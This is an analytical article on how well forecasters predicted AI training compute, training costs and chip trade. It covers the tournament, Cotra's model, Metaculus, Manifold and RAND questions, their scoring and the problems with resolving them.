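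Several teams believed that training costs had already stopped growing. One wrote that the cost of training had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", and put DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) in the same range as Google's language model PaLM (2022). Another compared GPT-3, which had cost only $4.6 million, with the far higher cost that the 2021 critique had calculated for a training run that kept to OpenAI's 2018 trend. A team also cited Carey's argument that companies could not afford to sustain that trend for much longer.

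These were good reasons to reject a doubling time of 3.4 months, but much weaker reasons to expect one of 8.4 years. By the time of the tournament, the larger collection of models up to early 2022 showed training compute doubling about every six months. That pace is slow enough to remain affordable for years longer, but it still implies fast growth in spending. Forecasters seem to have concluded from the failure of the 3.4-month trend that growth would end altogether.

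Another argument drew on a recent DeepMind result. Its researchers had trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that data would run short, models would shrink and developers would use less compute in the near term. It predicted that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". But the result concerned how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data, and a developer with more money could still increase both. Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 35 times as much.

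Forecasters also thought money would become scarcer. "The days of 'easy money' may be over", one team wrote, pointing to cuts at Meta and Google. Another suggested that the spending of recent years "was just researchers showing off". Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models. Some expected developers to build AI from many small parts, so total spending could rise while each experiment stayed cheap. Others pointed out that nobody wanted to run an experiment for more than a few months, which limits its cost unless developers can keep adding chips.

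The arguments for higher spending were shorter and, in hindsight, better. Forecasters argued that AI products would earn money that developers could reinvest, and that there was "strong competition between players with deep pockets". A few also considered a government megaproject or an economic boom caused by AI. The team that made the argument about earnings still had a median forecast of $25 million for 2024.

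Question 47 had a more basic problem. It asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS (10⁹ operations per second) on a widely used processor. Participants could look up the current price, but the article linked in the question was out of date. Five of the eight forecasters on one team relied on the old data, and the team warned in its summary that they were predicting prices "worse than the already achieved results". The team added that forecasts for 2024 should have been simple extrapolations with similar answers, and that the difference in data fully explained why they varied so much.

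For later dates, participants discussed a war over Taiwan, the physical limits of silicon and the chance that optical or quantum computing would replace it. One team cited a historical tenfold improvement every ten years, equivalent to the price halving every 3.0 years. The median forecast of 4.1 years was slower than both Cotra's and this long-run trend.

### How events overtook the forecasts

Question 46 asked about the most expensive experiment up to a given date, a figure that cannot fall over time. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the largest run so far was $60 million, so the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was already too low with more than a year to go. The experts' median equaled the 2023 estimate, so any more expensive run by the end of 2024 would make it too low as well.

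GPT-4's training run, which exceeded the forecast, may have finished before the forecasts closed. OpenAI trained the model during 2022 and released it in March 2023. The rules of question 46 counted undisclosed experiments, but Hadshar found little sign that forecasters had allowed for them. At least one team mentioned that the most expensive experiments might be secret, and gave this as a reason for a lower forecast. The delay between training and release also made the Metaculus crowd's forecast look more accurate. Its forecast for February 2023 was 1.8 times too high, but would have been about four times too low if OpenAI had announced GPT-4 a month earlier.

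The size of the superforecasters' error depends on how one counts the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the amortised cost of the chips for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini was in the tens of millions of dollars, which is within or close to the superforecasters' range. At cloud rental prices, estimates for the most expensive models released by the end of 2024 are roughly $100 million to $200 million, which is above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

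Two simple baselines provide a comparison for these errors. A no-change forecast in October 2022 would have been $10 million, the figure participants themselves gave as the current cost. A trend extrapolation could assume that compute doubled every 5.7 months, the best published estimate in early 2022, and that the price per unit of compute halved every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. Over the 26 months to the end of 2024, compute would grow 24-fold and its unit price would fall by a factor of 1.8, so the cost would grow 13-fold, to $130 million.

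| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Amount | Forecast ÷ outcome, if the outcome was $100 million | Forecast ÷ outcome, if it was $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Experts | $60 million | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Trend extrapolation | $130 million | 1.30 | 0.65 |

Both groups did better than the no-change forecast and worse than the trend forecast. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, though 14 to 21 people are too few to support a strong conclusion about the difference.

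The long-range forecasts have been less accurate. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was $300 million, and xAI appears to have passed it in 2025 with Grok 4. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At that rate, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 350 million GPU-hours, which costs $500 million to $700 million at $1.50 to $2 an hour.

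Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer. It was in 2020 dollars, so it equals about $1.2 billion in 2025 dollars, roughly twice the estimate for Grok 4, though an undisclosed run may have cost more. Cotra's forecast for 2021 was less accurate, since no known run that year came near the $80 million Cotra expected. Hadshar noted in 2023 that Cotra's 2025 figure was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the largest run to date. It was reasonable then to think that Cotra and the tournament forecasters would miss by similar factors.

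Epoch AI has since estimated that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, doubling about every nine and a half months. At that rate it would pass $1 billion around 2027. Even the pace Cotra expected after 2025 now looks slow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a later comparison with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, which showed that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods that use it.

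The result for hardware prices is less clear. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was above the superforecasters' whole range for 2024, and Hadshar concluded that Cotra's 2022 forecast was bound to be more accurate. Part of the gap between Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' arose because the XPT asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar thinks a two- to threefold discount explains most of the gap, although the forecasts differed by a factor of 5.4.

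Comparing such figures also requires converting the price of a chip into a price per operation, and the result depends heavily on the method. An H100 that costs $30,000 and runs at peak speed for four years delivers about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025. The same chip, rented for $2 an hour and used at 40 per cent of its peak, delivers 7 × 10¹⁷, the superforecasters' median. The two methods therefore differ by about as much as the two forecasts do. The first method suits Question 47 better because the question was about purchase prices.

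### What the cost forecasts meant for AI timelines

The institute chose these questions partly to use the answers in Cotra's model. With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46 per cent chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' median forecasts, the chance is 20 per cent (range 7 to 32 per cent). The median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. Most of this difference comes from two inputs, spending growth and the fall in the price of compute, and spending matters more.

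Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, a 2023 Epoch AI model that estimates the necessary compute from how language models improve as they grow. Epoch AI's inputs, which extrapolate past trends and include spending growth of 34 to 91 per cent a year, give a median date of 2036. The experts' inputs give 2052 and the superforecasters' give 2065. A forecast of the budget for one experiment can therefore delay the projected date by decades, and the superforecasters have since done worse on this input than on any other.

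Superforecasters' views on cost only partly explain why they doubted that transformative AI was near. A survey at the end of the tournament defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year, and their median probability of it by 2070 was 3.75 per cent. Cotra's model gives about 35 per cent with their own inputs, so most of them presumably rejected the model as well. Some of their answers were also inconsistent, since they gave growth of that size a 3 per cent chance by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070.

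### The accuracy study of 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first check of the tournament's short-term forecasts, covering 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The institute later counted 172 questions in the whole tournament, while *The Returns to Science* counts 59, presumably because the larger figure treats each date as a separate question. The summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

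However, the experts did better on AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
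| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than experts, but both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Equal accuracy overall may therefore hide a real advantage for one group on a particular subject. However, the four AI results are not independent,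 because they all reflect the same improvement in language models.

The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individuals did not beat a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation, while the median slightly beat the no-change forecast but not extrapolation. The institute notes that these baselines were favoured because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. AI spending changed quickly, so the no-change forecast did badly on it, but extrapolation was still more accurate than both the superforecasters and the experts.

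The institute's summary gives no results for compute questions. It lists "other AI progress indicators" among the subjects of the 38 questions, which could include the 2024 parts of questions 46 and 47, but it gives no outcome or score for either. Question 46 would have been hard to score because its rules left the answer to a panel of experts if no authoritative source existed, and the panel would have had to choose between cost estimates that differ severalfold.

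The study also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, so it offers little help deciding whose forecasts for 2050 to trust. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. Meanwhile, the institute has set up LEAP, a standing panel of experts whom it surveys repeatedly about AI.

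## Questions on the size and cost of training runs, 2023 to 2026

After 2022, forecasters kept predicting the size and cost of the largest training run, but the outcomes became harder to establish. OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for outsiders to calculate its training compute. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model today. However, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, OpenAI has not disclosed even the model's number of parameters. Platforms therefore often use Epoch AI's estimates to resolve their questions, and forecasters have to predict what Epoch AI will publish as well as what developers will do.

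### The most expensive run

Metaculus' question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* covers several years. By December 2024, it had 25 forecasters, and Metaculus had resolved one part at $178 million. That part was presumably the one for 2023, since 2024 was not yet over. The 17 people who forecast it had a combined median of $128 million, with half of the probability between $60 million and $214 million. The median was too low by a factor of 1.4, a much smaller error than the superforecasters made in 2022, when they expected $35 million for the end of 2024.

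The community's Baseline score was 18, a little better than a flat guess over the whole range. Its Peer score was 65, so the typical participant did far worse than the group. The size of the error also depends on how the training run is costed. The result of $178 million is in line with estimates based on cloud rental prices, but the crowd's median would have been too high compared with the much lower amortised estimates.

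After that first result, the median forecasts for the next three dates were $379 million, $873 million and more than $1 billion. If these dates were the ends of 2024, 2025 and 2026, participants expected the cost to grow 2.1-fold in the first year and 2.3-fold in the second, close to the past trend, which Epoch AI puts at 2.4-fold a year.

| Year | Metaculus median | Trend from $178 million in 2023 | Estimated outcome | Error of the median |
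|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $128 million | – | $178 million | 1.4 times too low |
| 2024 | $379 million | $427 million | at most about $200 million | at least 1.9 times too high |
| 2025 | $873 million | $1,025 million | $490 million | 1.8 times too high |

The outcome for 2025 is Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It assumes 246 million hours on H100 chips at about $2 an hour. A second calculation, from the chips' depreciation and electricity use, gives the same figure, but both use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI. To complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57 per cent of their peak speed, above the usual 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, the run would have cost about $700 million, and the crowd's median would have been only 1.25 times too high.

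A no-change forecast of $178 million would have beaten the crowd for 2024 but been too low by a factor of 2.8 for 2025. The crowd did slightly better than the trend in both years, but the outcomes are too uncertain for the difference to matter.

The question's scale ended at $1 billion, so forecasts for its last date could not distinguish a participant who expected a run to cost $1.1 billion from one who expected $5 billion. Manifold's yes-or-no question *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced* uses the same threshold, with a deadline at the end of 2026. It can be resolved by a developer's disclosure or by a reliable calculation from disclosed compute and market prices. The displayed probability was 55 per cent, but this was only the starting price because nobody had traded yet.

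### The largest run

*What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022) is the main Metaculus question on size. It opened on 12 October 2022, had 93 forecasters at one count and 98 in 2026, and stays open until 2123. In mid-2025 Metaculus displayed a figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for it. This equals Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it may have reflected the existing record more than any view of the future. The word "estimated" in the title means that forecasters are predicting a published estimate.

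Some questions on size are too remote to be very informative. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* concerns the largest training run before the world economy grows that fast. Its eight forecasters had a median of 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and their forecasts ranged from 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹, more than ten orders of magnitude.

Traders on Manifold have mostly bet on whether and where someone would pass a given threshold. Prices from the first half of 2025 for several of these questions appear alongside Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*. Three of the questions had a deadline at the end of 2025. The Brier scores below are calculated using the public evidence as the outcome.

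| Question | Price | Public evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will any run use more than 10²⁸ FLOP before 2026? | 9% | The largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶, a factor of 20 less | 0.01 |
| Will a run in China exceed 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026? | 52% | No such run was known | 0.27 |
| Will the largest run at the end of 2025 be in the United States? | 89% | xAI trained Grok 4 in Memphis, Tennessee | 0.01 |

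Traders did well on the two questions with a fairly obvious answer and badly on the one about China, where a forecast of 50 per cent would have done slightly better. They were even more confident about the following year. The price of Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*, which has a deadline at the end of 2026, rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 85 per cent in the first half of 2025, then fell to 73 per cent in 2026.

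When traders gave 85 per cent to a run above 10²⁶ FLOP in China, they gave only 82 per cent to one above 10²⁵ by the same deadline. These prices contradict each other, since every run above 10²⁶ is also above 10²⁵. Anyone who bought a "yes" share in the lower threshold and a "no" share in the higher one would have paid 0.97 mana and been certain to get back at least 1. Traders on a busy exchange would have closed this gap quickly, but these markets are tiny. The 10²⁶ question had 13 traders and a total volume of 539 mana, about half of what Manifold gives each new user.

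The market holds so little money that one careless trader can move the price. In the spring of 2026 an automated trader bet on "no" on the grounds that the largest known run inside China, for DeepSeek-V3, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that Chinese companies were increasingly training in Singapore and Malaysia, where runs would not count. Later a bot switched from "no" to "yes" on the grounds that DeepSeek-V3 and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series were at 15 to 30 per cent of the threshold, so compute had to grow only three- to sevenfold. But the bot's own figure for DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 3.3 per cent of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so compute would have to grow thirtyfold.

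The question about the best freely downloadable model on 1 July 2025 had only five traders, and its list of answers left out the range between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Traders thought 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ was the most likely range, at 33 per cent. DeepSeek's models were among the best of this kind at the time. If one of them counts as the best, the right answer was 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, which traders gave 12 per cent.

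In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the American research organisation RAND, asked about the next threshold, 10²⁷ FLOP. Its question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), counts models published before 1 June 2027, and participants give separate probabilities for American and other developers. According to its *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus in mid-December 2025 was 81 per cent for an American developer and 55 per cent for a non-American one. By late January 2026 the platform's figures were 86 and 56 per cent.

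Extrapolation made the American answer look safe. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with half the required 10²⁷ FLOP, and at the usual growth of fivefold a year, someone would have reached the threshold that December. Nobody is known to have done so. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. Extrapolating from Grok 4 to Astra's release date would have given a record of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 3.5 times too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 1.9 times too low. This is a rare case in which assuming no growth in training compute produced a smaller error than assuming the usual growth.

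One cause was a change in how developers used their chips. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model after its main training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies spent heavily on experiments to find good training methods before committing to a long run. It also notes that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals. But Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next main model, and the estimate for Astra suggests it was right.

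The consensus of 55 or 56 per cent for a non-American developer is harder to defend. The top seven models on Epoch AI's list all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and a foreign developer would have to overtake all seven within months. In early 2025, Manifold's traders had given a Chinese run above 10²⁷ FLOP only a 44 per cent chance, with seven more months to do it.

### Resolving a question with an estimate

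Under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules, administrators use the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise they wait for Epoch AI's estimate, or consult experts if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. They ignore the labels "confident", "likely" and "speculative" that Epoch AI attaches to its figures.

About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no estimate of training compute, including many of the newest leading models. If a developer has disclosed too little about a model and its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate the compute from benchmark results. It collects models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. This method may overestimate the compute if the developer has found a more efficient way to train. Epoch AI reduces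 this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency, but choosing those models requires judgment.

An invented example shows how much the error matters for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the highest estimate is 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁷. Suppose also that the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. The distance from the estimate to the threshold, in standard deviations, is

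log₁₀(10/7) ÷ log₁₀(3) = 0.155 ÷ 0.477 ≈ 0.32.

A bell curve has 37 per cent of its area beyond that point, so there is a 37 per cent chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁷, but the question still resolves "no". If the estimate is already final, a forecaster who wants a good score should forecast almost zero rather than 37 per cent.

Epoch AI's labels denote 90 per cent ranges, which extend 1.645 standard deviations either way, so a "confident" range of a factor of 3 has a standard deviation of a factor of 1.95. The table applies the same calculation to each label, for both the invented estimate and Astra's.

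| Label (90 per cent range) | Chance that the truth exceeds 10²⁷ if the estimate is 7 × 10²⁶ | The same chance if the estimate is 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 30% | 46% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 40% | 48% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 43% | 49% |

The odds that OpenAI has already passed the threshold are thus close to even, whichever label applies. The details OpenAI has released do not settle the question. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". If each GPU did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of the peak for its generation, 100,000 of them would reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 109 days and 10²⁷ in 116 days, and outsiders cannot tell whether the run lasted the extra week.

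Estimates also change, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes Epoch AI's warning that speculative figures may change substantially as more information appears. If Epoch AI raised its figure for Astra by 7 per cent before June 2027, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question would resolve "yes" for an American developer without anyone training another model. If Epoch AI doubled its figure for Grok 4, the administrators would void the question, because xAI published Grok 4 before the question opened and the rules exclude thresholds that someone had already passed. A difference in counting convention could have the same effect, because some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and Epoch AI counts it as two, so the figure for the same run can be twice as large.

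The record may be too high, because the highest of many uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. An upward error helps a model reach the top. The record may also be too low, because a model without an estimate may be larger than any on the list. Nobody has the data to say which bias is greater.

Delays in Epoch AI's data cause a smaller problem. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but a compute figure can take longer. An Epoch AI summary online in September 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative resolves the question as of the model's publication date and does not score later forecasts, so forecasters gain nothing by waiting for Epoch AI's number.

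Manifold's questions about China, by contrast, resolve "no" unless a credible public report appears by the deadline that places the run in China and includes a valid calculation of its FLOP. A secret run of any size would therefore count as "no", so the price reflects both the chance of a large run and the chance that someone documents it. Manifold's *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)*, which covers the end of 2030, likewise resolves "no" unless credible evidence puts the largest run in the United States. Its 14 traders gave "yes" a 75 per cent chance, and part of the remaining 25 per cent may reflect the risk of non-disclosure more than the risk that another country will lead.

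A reporting rule does not help when the reports disagree. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* had a deadline at the end of 2024 and a price of 77 per cent, from nine traders. One of them asked whether GLM-4, a Chinese language model, counted. In 2026, comments on the market for 10²⁶ FLOP still gave incompatible figures for Chinese models, on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. One put the largest known domestic run at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another put a Qwen model at 1.5 × 10²⁵. The China question's background text named GPT-3 as the largest run reported as of 2023, although Metaculus had recognised one almost nine times as large by February of that year.

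A question may have no practical deadline. Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* concerns the first model to reach a particular risk level in Anthropic's safety policy. It can resolve only after a credible report of that model's training compute, and its closing date is in the year 9999.

### The question that Metaculus annulled

A government that required developers to report their compute could have been a better source than outside estimates. On 15 February 2024, Metaculus opened a question that relied on such a source, *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024). It set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a deadline of the end of 2025. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, when the community prediction from 31 forecasters was 90 per cent.

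President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, had required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on the day Metaculus annulled the question. The revocation is very probably the reason for the annulment, given the timing and Metaculus's practice of annulling questions whose rules no longer fit the facts, but this evidence is circumstantial. If the problem had been uncertainty about a model's size, Metaculus should have ruled the question "ambiguous", and with more than eleven months left, it did not need to rule yet.

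Metaculus could have left the question open instead of annulling it, because officials could still have declared in 2025 that a model had passed the threshold, with or without an order. If they never did, the question would have resolved "no" and the 90 per cent forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.81. The forecasters were right about the compute itself, because in February 2025, within weeks of the annulment, Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ FLOP. If Metaculus had used Epoch AI as its source, the same forecast would have scored 0.01.

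The prediction hardly reflected the chance that the order would be repealed, even after the election of November 2024. Forecasters may have left this out deliberately. They lose nothing on an annulled question, so anyone who expected Metaculus to annul this one after a repeal had good reason to forecast as if the order would survive. The 90 per cent is best read as the chance of a government finding if the reporting rules stayed in place.

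### What counts as one run

All these questions are written as if a training run has a clear beginning and end. Until 2024 this was nearly true of language models. Developers spent almost all the compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They then adjusted the model in a short second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning. Epoch AI says pretraining typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

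Around September 2024, developers began to get much better results from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training. Developers then scaled up post-training compute, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would equal it in eight months if pretraining compute stayed the same.

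Traders on Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* have been betting on whether, before 2026, a developer would use more FLOP to fine-tune a leading language model than to pretrain it. Fine-tuning includes all reinforcement learning and deliberate later training on synthetic data, which is text produced by other models. Training on a mixture of text and images counts as pretraining by default. The creator planned to resolve the question as ambiguous if developers merged the two stages.

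The price was 22 per cent in 2024 and 42 per cent shortly before the original closing date. On 9 January 2026 the creator reopened the question until the end of the year, because it was unclear whether any model had met the condition. The price was later 37 per cent, with 24 traders. If the matter is still unclear at the end of 2026, Manifold will cancel the bets, so the price, like the forecast on the annulled Metaculus question, is the chance of "yes" if there is a clear answer.

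The discussion centred on Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This figure compares only the two models' reinforcement learning and does not show how either amount compares with pretraining. One commenter on Manifold called Grok 4 perhaps the strongest candidate but described the evidence as "pretty weak".

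Even if a developer disclosed its GPU-hours for pretraining and reinforcement learning, the Manifold question would remain open. During reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a company that spent equal GPU-hours on both would do half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. The answer on Manifold would then be "no", even though the company had split its costs evenly.

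The definition also affects records. Epoch AI's compute figure for a model covers pretraining, fine-tuning and the training of any pretrained model used as a component. A developer might pretrain a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, add 3 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning and release it, then continue training that version with another 3 × 10²⁶ and release the result. The second release would have a total of 10²⁷ FLOP, although no single stage exceeded 4 × 10²⁶. It would meet the RAND Forecasting Initiative's condition, which concerns the compute used to train a model. Manifold's wording refers to a "training run", so traders there could reasonably disagree about whether the release qualifies.

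Epoch AI also notes that when a smaller model learns from synthetic data written by a larger one, it is unclear whether the larger model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's total. The usual definition also excludes experiments, which have become a large part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, whose final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. A forecaster who foresaw that increase in spending could easily have predicted a larger run and been wrong.

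## Questions on chip production and export controls, 2020 to 2026

Users of Foretell, the platform from which the RAND Forecasting Initiative grew, began forecasting the chip trade in 2020. Metaculus, Manifold and Good Judgment Open (the public site of a company that employs superforecasters) later posted questions about Huawei's chips, export rules and Nvidia's sales. Most of these questions are easier to resolve than questions about training runs, because customs offices publish trade figures, governments publish their rules and Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter.

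### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Foretell, a pilot project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had about 1,000 registered forecasters in October 2020, mostly graduate students. A University of Maryland laboratory that works for the US government later made it part of a larger programme, INFER (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). In 2024 INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), where RAND's analysts forecast alongside outside volunteers.

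Policymakers usually ask questions that are too broad to resolve, such as whether tensions between the United States and China will increase. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how Foretell broke these questions down. Its staff started with a scenario three to seven years away, listed the developments that would lead to it and chose published statistics to measure each development. For US-China tensions they used trade between the two countries, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Forecasters saw the past values of each statistic and predicted the next ones.

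Foretell compared the crowd's forecast with a projection from past data, which is a form of trend extrapolation, and called the difference the trend departure:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95 per cent interval.

Dividing each departure from the projection by the interval's width lets a small surprise in a steady series count as much as a large one in an erratic series. For US-China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, a departure of −0.8, and the outcome was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. The crowd's error was 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5. To measure tensions as a whole, Foretell averaged the departures of all four statistics.

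CSET published an analysis of the first 16 such questions to resolve, none of which was about chips. The crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the projection. In another version of the analysis, the errors were 0.28 and 0.54, and the crowd was more accurate on nine statistics, less accurate on two and equally accurate on five. About a third of the crowd's advantage came from one statistic, the share of software jobs open to remote workers. Forecasters in 2020 could take the pandemic into account, but the projection used only data from earlier years. CSET warned that the sample was small and that some forecasters might have seen part of the data before answering.

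The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since ended. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 questions, 298 of which were scored. The archive ranks individual forecasters against one another, so the rankings do not show how accurate the crowd was. The question about 10²⁷ FLOP was due to close in June 2027 and will probably never be resolved.

### The chip trade

According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Foretell built its chip industry scenarios from two variables: China's access to foreign chips and its access to the foreign machines that make them. If China cannot import the machines, it will keep depending on imported chips. The table shows how the platform's crowd did on five questions from this period.

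| Question | Forecasting closed | Most likely answer, according to the crowd | Actual answer | Probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many of five Chinese chipmakers will face new US export controls in 2021? | 1 April 2021 | None (64%) | None | 64% |
| Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment in 2021 | 1 March 2021 | $30–40 billion (38%) | $40–50 billion | 13% |
| US chip exports to China in 2022 | 1 January 2023 | $8.5–10 billion (71%) | $8.5–10 billion | 71% |
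| Chinese chip imports in 2022 | 1 January 2023 | $380–410 billion (40%) | Over $410 billion | 36% |
| Will Intel start volume production of 3-nanometre chips by September 2023? | 17 September 2023 | No (95%) | No | 95% |

The crowd gave the right answer more probability than an even spread would have on every question except the one on equipment imports. An even spread would have given the right answer 33 per cent on the first question, 20 per cent on each of the next three and 50 per cent on the last. On the equipment question, *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), the crowd gave 75 per cent to a total between $20 billion and $40 billion, which was too low. It also underestimated how much China would buy in the 2021 question on Chinese chip imports.

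Forecasters on the first two questions had to make their final forecasts nine or ten months before the end of the year, so the 64 per cent in *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) was a real, though cautious, forecast. The two questions about 2022 closed after the year had ended, when only official statistics were missing. The 71 per cent in *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021) is therefore less impressive than it looks. Forecasters also waited almost 22 months after forecasting closed for the platform to resolve the equipment question.

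The Intel forecast comes from *Of the following companies, which will start volume production* (2022), which also covered TSMC and Samsung. Both met the deadline. The archive gives each a final probability of 0 per cent, probably because those answers had already closed, so these figures can't be used to judge the crowd's accuracy. Forecasters had the companies' own schedules to work from. TSMC had announced production for the second half of 2022, and Samsung had postponed its start from 2021 to 2022.

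Metaculus' *What percentage of Taiwan Semiconductor's employees will be located outside of Taiwan* (2025) measures TSMC's expansion abroad, including its plant in Arizona, only indirectly. Its 34 forecasters expected 22.4 per cent of TSMC's employees to work outside Taiwan and China at the end of 2029. The share of employees abroad is a poor guide to the share of output, since the foreign plants may use more or fewer workers per wafer.

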